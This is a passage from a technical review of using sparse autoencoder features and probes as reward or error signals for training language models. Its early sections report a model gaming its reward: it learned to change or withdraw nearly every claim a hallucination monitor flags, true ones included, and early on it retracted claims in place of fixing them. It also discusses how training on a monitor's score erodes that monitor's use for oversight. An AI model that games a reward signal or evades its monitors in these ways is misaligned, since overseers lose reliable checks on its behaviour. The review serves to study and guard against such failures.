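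The model also didn't avoid errors by saying less. On its own, it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a 2-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

However, the results in the appendix show that the model learned to change or withdraw nearly every claim that the monitor flags, including true ones. The monitor flags about one true claim per answer. Before training, the model kept between 29% and 43% of these true claims, depending on the run. After training, it kept practically none.

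The model spoils some true claims because it earns no reward for keeping a claim. The grading probes can't discourage this either, because their training data contained only corrections and retractions of unsupported claims, never needless corrections of true ones. The 58% figure already counts the spoiled claims as new errors, so they don't inflate it. But the harm would grow if a developer used a monitor that raised more false alarms.

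Early in training, the model took another shortcut by retracting claims instead of fixing them, which was an easier way to earn a reward. After 60 of the 360 steps, it properly retracted about half of the correctly flagged claims, up from 13%, while the share it fixed had fallen from 4% to between 2% and 3%. The researchers had anticipated this and included an adjustable penalty that grows when retractions exceed 40% of the attempts. By step 96, proper retractions had dropped to about 20% and fixes had risen to 10%. Without the penalty, the model might well have continued to retract nearly everything.

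Inserted corrections also derailed about 3% of the answers. In one, the model was explaining a US Supreme Court case about a lumber company when it inserted a retraction claiming it had never heard of the case. It then alternated between describing the case and retracting its description. Prasad and colleagues attribute these failures to never having trained the model on answers with inserted corrections.

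### Optimisation pressure on a readout

When a measurement of a model's internal state becomes a training target, the model may learn to satisfy the measurement without producing the behaviour it is meant to indicate. The strength of this pressure depends on which hidden states the measurement uses, whether the target stays the same during training, and what other objectives the model has to satisfy.

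| | SAEPO | FPO | Probe rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states that the signal reads | Those of the model in training | Those of the model in training, compared with stored reference values | Those of the frozen original model |
| Target | Changes with each new group of answers | Fixed | Fixed |
| Other terms in the objective | A program's check of the final answer | Human preference pairs | Checks for readability and specificity, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model |
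| Check on the result | Benchmarks with known answers or tests | Chat benchmarks | Gemini with web search |

SAEPO computes its score from the hidden states of the model being trained, so those states could change in ways that raise the score. The contrast between right and wrong answers limits this. If the model learns a habit that makes its answers look correct, the habit will soon appear in wrong answers too and stop receiving credit. A fixed probe has no such built-in correction. SAEPO also changes only how credit is assigned during training, and its gains appear on benchmarks with answers that a program can check.

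Zhao and colleagues tested whether their frozen SAE still fits Qwen3-1.7B after training by giving the model the same texts before and after. The cosine similarity between hidden states and their reconstructions fell only from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940 on maths. Of the 1,000 features that fired most often before training, at least 94% were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. So the SAE still describes the hidden states, but the test doesn't show that each feature still responds to the same content, which matters more for using the labels.

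In a related test, Prasad and colleagues had the grading probes choose the best of 32 attempts, once using the hidden states of the original model and once using those of the trained model. The chosen attempts were equally good, so a developer can run the finished system without keeping the original model in memory. But the training never rewarded the model for changing its own hidden states, so this result doesn't show whether a probe would stay accurate if it read those states during training. Prasad and colleagues think that with the frozen model, learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, and they say that more training could change this.

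Training on a readout also makes it less useful for monitoring. A probe that flags hallucinations is useful in deployment because nobody has trained the model to influence its score. Once that score becomes a reward, a low rate of warnings is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, and a developer needs another check that was not used in training. This experiment used Gemini as that check on the grading probes. It used the two monitoring probes only to select which claims to work on, not to provide the reward.

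Training puts pressure on any imperfect reward, and interpretability signals aren't necessarily the weakest option. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained Gemma on its own written grades from 1 to 10 instead of the probes, and it ended up hallucinating more. Written grades were also worse for choosing among finished attempts. When the untrained model made 256 attempts at each claim, picking the best one with the probes gave a proper fix or retraction for 34% of the correctly flagged claims, compared with 22% for written grades. When a probe's result is uncertain, the researchers suggest passing the decision to a more expensive checker.

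### Features as actions

Some methods train a system to act on features, which is easy to confuse with training it on a reward computed from them. In *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy chooses one SAE feature at each token to amplify in the language model's hidden state. The feature activations are not the policy's reward.

The purpose is to find out what features do. Running an SAE over a text shows which features fire, but not which of them would change the output if amplified. Researchers can use the log of features the policy amplified at each token to find the tokens where the choice of feature decides whether the answer is correct. *Control Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method improved Gemma 2 2B's results on tests of knowledge, school maths, social bias and the handling of harmful requests. The useful features were mostly about syntax in early layers and about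 meaning in later ones.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) takes a similar approach to preference training. It uses SimPO on a public set of preference pairs to train an adapter, a small added network, to steer SAE features. The training signal comes from the pairs, as in other preference methods.

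## How reliable the meanings given to features are

Deleting a feature from a reward model, raising its weight, or treating its activation as a warning works only if the feature fires on what its label describes and on little else. Several groups have measured how often features meet this condition. How much an inaccurate label matters depends on how the reward or error signal uses the feature.

### How a label gets its score

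Cunningham and colleagues checked their labels by simulation, in which a language model predicts a feature's activation strengths from the label alone. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which GPT-3.5 makes these predictions for five text fragments that activate the feature strongly and five random ones.

Simulation is expensive, so newer methods ask yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage, and in fuzzing, whether it fires on a highlighted token. SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, scores labels by the share of passages the model gets right, a formula that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out. If half the test passages activate the feature, a useless label such as "text" still scores 0.5, because it fits every passage. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) avoids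 this with a harmonic mean:

score = 2 r⁺ r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

r⁺ is the share of active passages that the label matches, and r⁻ is the share of inactive passages that it does not match. The label "text" matches every passage, so r⁻ and the score are both 0.

### Strong and weak activations

Any of these scores can mislead if the active test passages are mostly those where the feature fires strongly. Suppose a feature has the label "refuses a dangerous request" and fires on 1,000 tokens of some test text:

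| Activations | Tokens | Average strength | Tokens that fit the label | Total activation | Activation from tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 8 | 95 | 800 | 760 |
| Weak | 900 | 1 | 180 | 900 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.7 | 275 | 1,700 | 940 |

Suppose also that the label is right about every inactive passage. If the active half of the test comes from the strong tokens, the label is right on 95% of that half and scores about 0.98 overall. If the active half comes from all active tokens, the label scores only 0.64. In this example, about 45% of the feature's total activation comes from text that isn't a refusal.

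This matters when a reward adds up activations over a response. A refusal with one activation of 8 scores 8, while a long recipe with twelve activations of 1 scores 12, so the recipe is wrongly ranked as the better refusal. Dividing by length, as SAFER does, corrects the ranking only if the recipe is more than 1.5 times as long as the refusal. Taking the maximum corrects it by giving the refusal 8 and the recipe 1. A threshold of 4 would also work here, but it would discard the 180 weak activations that do fit the label.

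These numbers are made up, but real features are also harder to interpret when they activate weakly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this without using labels. A judge saw five short passages, four that activate a feature at similar strength and one that doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 features from a small language model, the researchers, acting as judges, were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% on the strongest activations. Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest tenth of activations than on the weakest tenth.

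In a second test, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength from the rest. When that passage activated it weakly and the other four were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. So for many features, strong and weak activations come from visibly different text, and an activation of 8 doesn't necessarily indicate eight times as much of the same thing as an activation of 1.

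### Features that miss matching text

A feature can also fail to fire on text that fits its meaning. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took 15 passages that activate a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They left the feature's label out of the prompt after early trials showed that including it made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because labels are sometimes too general.

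One study examined an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features fired reliably on new passages meant to match the originals. But of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages matched, people compared the originals with 62 new passages that had not activated their feature, without knowing which kind they were looking at. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for new passages that did activate the feature.

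The 6% share is small, but it covers only the features left after the researchers excluded 79% of those they sampled from this SAE. They excluded features that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the passage was cut short. The remaining features may be simpler than average. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, across seven types of SAE.

An error detector built on a feature with low sensitivity misses errors. If a reward penalises such a feature, training can move the model towards harmful wording that doesn't activate it. The label score doesn't reveal this problem because it uses only passages where the feature fires and random text, which rarely contains the concept.

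### When a specific feature replaces a general one

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with L may fail to fire on "lion" because the SAE has a separate feature for that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty.

Suppose the hidden state for algebra text is m + g, where m is the direction for maths in general, g is the direction for algebra, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. Two separate features rebuild this state with an activation of 1 each, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing along (m + g)/√2 rebuilds it just as well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore has a lower loss if the algebra feature includes the maths direction and the maths feature stays off on algebra text.

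The proof covers every degree of absorption, from none to full. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while the sparsity loss falls as absorption increases, as long as the specific concept sometimes occurs. A TopK rule should create a similar incentive, because absorption frees one of the k places.

Absorption affects the signals in different ways:

- A detector based on the general feature alone fails exactly where the SAE has a more specific feature. A feature for harmful requests could miss requests about poisons if poisons have their own feature.
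- The split of a reward into feature contributions keeps the right total, because the algebra feature contributes u · m + u · g. But a person who lowers the weight of the maths feature won't affect algebra text at all.
- Similarity between codes can disappear. Without absorption, a general maths token has the code (1, 0) and an algebra token (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. With full absorption the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1.41), and the cosine is 0. A method like SAEPO would then treat the two tokens as unrelated.

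A learned head can compensate by giving the specific feature its own weight, but only if the training data contain enough examples of it.

*DECODE* (2026) describes a related problem called incoherent splitting, where two features divide a concept along an arbitrary boundary. For example, two features might each fire on some mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the two sets, so no label could describe either feature accurately.

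### Different features from the same data

If an SAE found the concepts the language model uses, training it twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

Features have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. In SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia-160m, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160m,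 about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Wider SAEs shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. TopK SAEs were less consistent than those trained with an L1 penalty. Shared features had better label scores on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a label score of 0.87, while its closest match in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words. A high label score therefore doesn't mean that another SAE would contain the feature.

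More training data makes features more reproducible, but reproducible features need much more data than good reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on a small share of the data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of features that matched under the same 0.7 rule for Gemma 2 2B.

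| Type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed hidden states almost as well as the full ones. Two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same feature number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. With different starting weights, the shares of matched features might be even lower. With more data, label scores did not rise steadily and absorption did not reliably fall.

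Features that SAEs don't share seem to matter less than those they do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features appeared in nearly all of the SAEs, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The 75% figure is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's, probably because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used narrower SAEs on a smaller model and matched only decoder directions.

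The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described parts of words. Removing unstable features affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

Instability may do little harm to a score that uses thousands of features, but retraining the SAE could remove a detector built on one feature. An unstable feature can still matter for a rare error, because an average over ordinary text gives little information about rare events.

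### Comparison with partly random SAEs

Giving the same test to an SAE that couldn't learn as much is another way to check whether a score reflects what an SAE has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features, 20 active at a time, to match the data.

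In artificial data where some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. This is a problem for error signals, because the errors a developer most wants to catch may be rare. The data had no correlations between concepts, though, so SAEs trained on real data may do better or worse.

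The researchers then trained three restricted versions of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 features and 160 active per token. The first has a decoder fixed at random directions, the second has a random encoder, and the third has a decoder whose directions must stay within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 of their random starting directions. The table shows the results for BatchTopK.

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature | Accuracy of the best five features | Causal editing score |
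|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The accuracies are for classifying texts by properties such as topic or language, where guessing gives 0.50. For the causal editing score, the researchers copy feature activations from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there.

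Label scores were also close, averaging 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with the nearly random decoder, with 200 features scored for each. With the random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained SAEs. Across all their models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single features and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The version that comes closest is also far from random, because its encoder trains freely and its directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

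The results show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence for the meaning given to any individual feature. With 74,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance. The comparison is also easy to run on a reward signal, and SARM's test with a random encoder was one example.

### Whether the benchmarks can be trusted

Developers often choose an SAE by its SAEBench results. Chanin tested six SAEBench benchmarks in three ways. He reran each one five times on the same SAE to see how much the score varied by chance. He tracked the scores during training, when they should generally rise. He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features to see whether better SAEs scored higher.

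Two benchmarks, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR trains a probe on biased data, for example where every doctor is a man, then deletes the features most closely tied to the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP deletes the features tied to one class and checks whether this harms the probe for that class more than the others. When 500 features were deleted, both scores fell as training went on. On the artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR with 10 deleted features. With 500 deleted features, SCR's rank correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

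The Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) benchmarks are the closest to what developers do when they delete unwanted features from a reward model, but a good score on either is little reason to expect such a deletion to work.

Classification with a few features was the most reliable test, and its rank correlations with true quality were between 0.48 and 0.87. Label scores varied little between reruns, and differences above about 0.016 were reliable. But artificial data contain no text to label, so Chanin couldn't check whether label scores track true quality, and they could be consistently wrong.

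Small differences between SAEs were hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were simple reconstruction measures. On many of the others, a different variant scored best for each starting point. Someone choosing an SAE for a reward signal will therefore learn more by comparing a few candidates on the task itself.

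### Whether features cause what they seem to mean

All the label scores above measure when a feature fires, but researchers also use features to steer models, or delete features, which requires knowing what a feature does. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, SAE features did worse than both prompting and difference-in-means, according to Chanin's summary. Difference-in-means steers along the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without a concept.

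Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain part of the problem. Researchers usually select features whose activations go up and down with some behaviour. But ordinary text moves the hidden state in only some directions, and an edit may push it in a direction that the text never covers. Data on activations alone then can't show how the model will respond. What does show it is the gradient, which measures how the output changes when the hidden state changes slightly:

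predicted effect = average of (edit · gradient)

For example, deleting a feature with an activation of 3 changes the hidden state by −3 times the feature's direction. If moving one unit along that direction lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.02, the deletion should raise it by about 0.06. Estimating the per-unit effect with a gradient takes one backward pass per prompt.

In one case, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that a standard importance test ranked first barely changed that probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it is an illustration rather than evidence.

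The main results cover four pairs of models and SAEs. When deleting a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. A regression on activations was right in only 17% to 35%, worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the regression uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires only earlier. Features selected by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation. However, a feature's large effect doesn't show that its label is accurate.

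These findings matter for deleting formatting features, steering away from a backdoor, and explaining a reward below the last layer. They also matter for training on a feature that merely accompanies good answers, because the model may learn to produce the feature without giving good answers. They don't weaken a plain error detector, which only has to fire when there is an error.

### After further training

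An SAE's features describe the model it was trained on, and reinforcement learning changes that model. There is little direct evidence on how well the features still apply afterwards. In SAEPO, the cosine between hidden states and their reconstructions fell only slightly during training, but the minimum reconstruction error it implies rose by roughly half on maths, from about 8% to 12% or 13%. This minimum is 1 minus the squared cosine, measured as a share of the hidden state's squared length.

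Zhao and colleagues individually checked only the 1,000 most common features, which wouldn't include a feature for a rare error. Correlating each feature's activations before and after training, token by token on the same passages, would be more informative.

The fit probably also depends on the layer, as it did in SteerRM, and on the amount of training, which was small in OpenAI's toxic persona study.

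### What defenders of SAEs reply

Better designs might fix these problems, but the evidence for one of them, Matryoshka SAEs, is mixed. These SAEs train nested groups of features. The smallest group has to reconstruct the hidden state on its own, so a general feature in it can't depend on a more specific feature in a later group to represent part of its concept. This should reduce absorption, but the learned features may not be closer to the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data that included hierarchies. The average cosine between true directions and their closest learned ones was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for plain TopK, both with 20 active features. The test used settings chosen for a different dataset, so it may be unfair to Matryoshka.

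Instability between training runs may be easier to fix. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear. After brief tuning, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. The method requires several training runs, and the tuning made some features less stable.

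A second reply is that a detector should combine a group of related features instead of relying on one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different SAEs span similar subspaces, so two SAEs may describe the same region of hidden-state space with different axes. Korznikov and colleagues object that fully trained SAEs were only 3% to 8% better than the best restricted version even when a classifier could use five features. They also point out that people label, steer and delete features one at a time.

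The third reply is to use SAEs for a different purpose. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues that makes this argument in its title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up hidden states rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

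Most of the evidence suggests that SAE features are better suited to discovering properties than to serving as reward signals. A misleading feature wastes some time when a person is looking for ideas, but they can check it before acting on it. If the feature is used as a reward signal, the same mistake affects every response, and training then amplifies it. Once an SAE has revealed a property worth detecting, a developer can collect labelled examples and train a probe. The main exception is a signal such as SAEPO's, which uses thousands of features without interpreting any of them.

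### Checks before using a feature as a score

The first three checks apply when someone chooses or explains features by their labels. The sixth applies to edits, and the rest apply to any signal built from features.

1. Sample passages from every level of activation, not just the strongest, and work out how much of the total activation comes from text that fits the label. In the refusal example this was only 55%.
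2. Write new examples of the property, including other phrasings and languages, and count how often the feature fires. With 50 examples, a feature that fires on 90% of them has a standard error of about 4 points. If it misses some, look for more specific features that fire instead.
3. Test near misses, such as a story that quotes a refusal, and texts that differ only in length, formatting or punctuation.
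4. Train a second SAE from a different random start, rebuild the signal and compare the scores of the two versions on the same responses.
5. Build the same signal from an SAE with a random decoder, from raw hidden states, and from simple cues such as length or word counts. If one of these does as well, the SAE's features aren't what makes the signal work.
6. Before deleting or steering a feature, estimate the effect with gradients, then make the edit and measure it. Compare the result with edits to other features that fire about as often and as strongly.
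7. Repeat the relevant checks on the language model during and after training, using text that it writes at that point.
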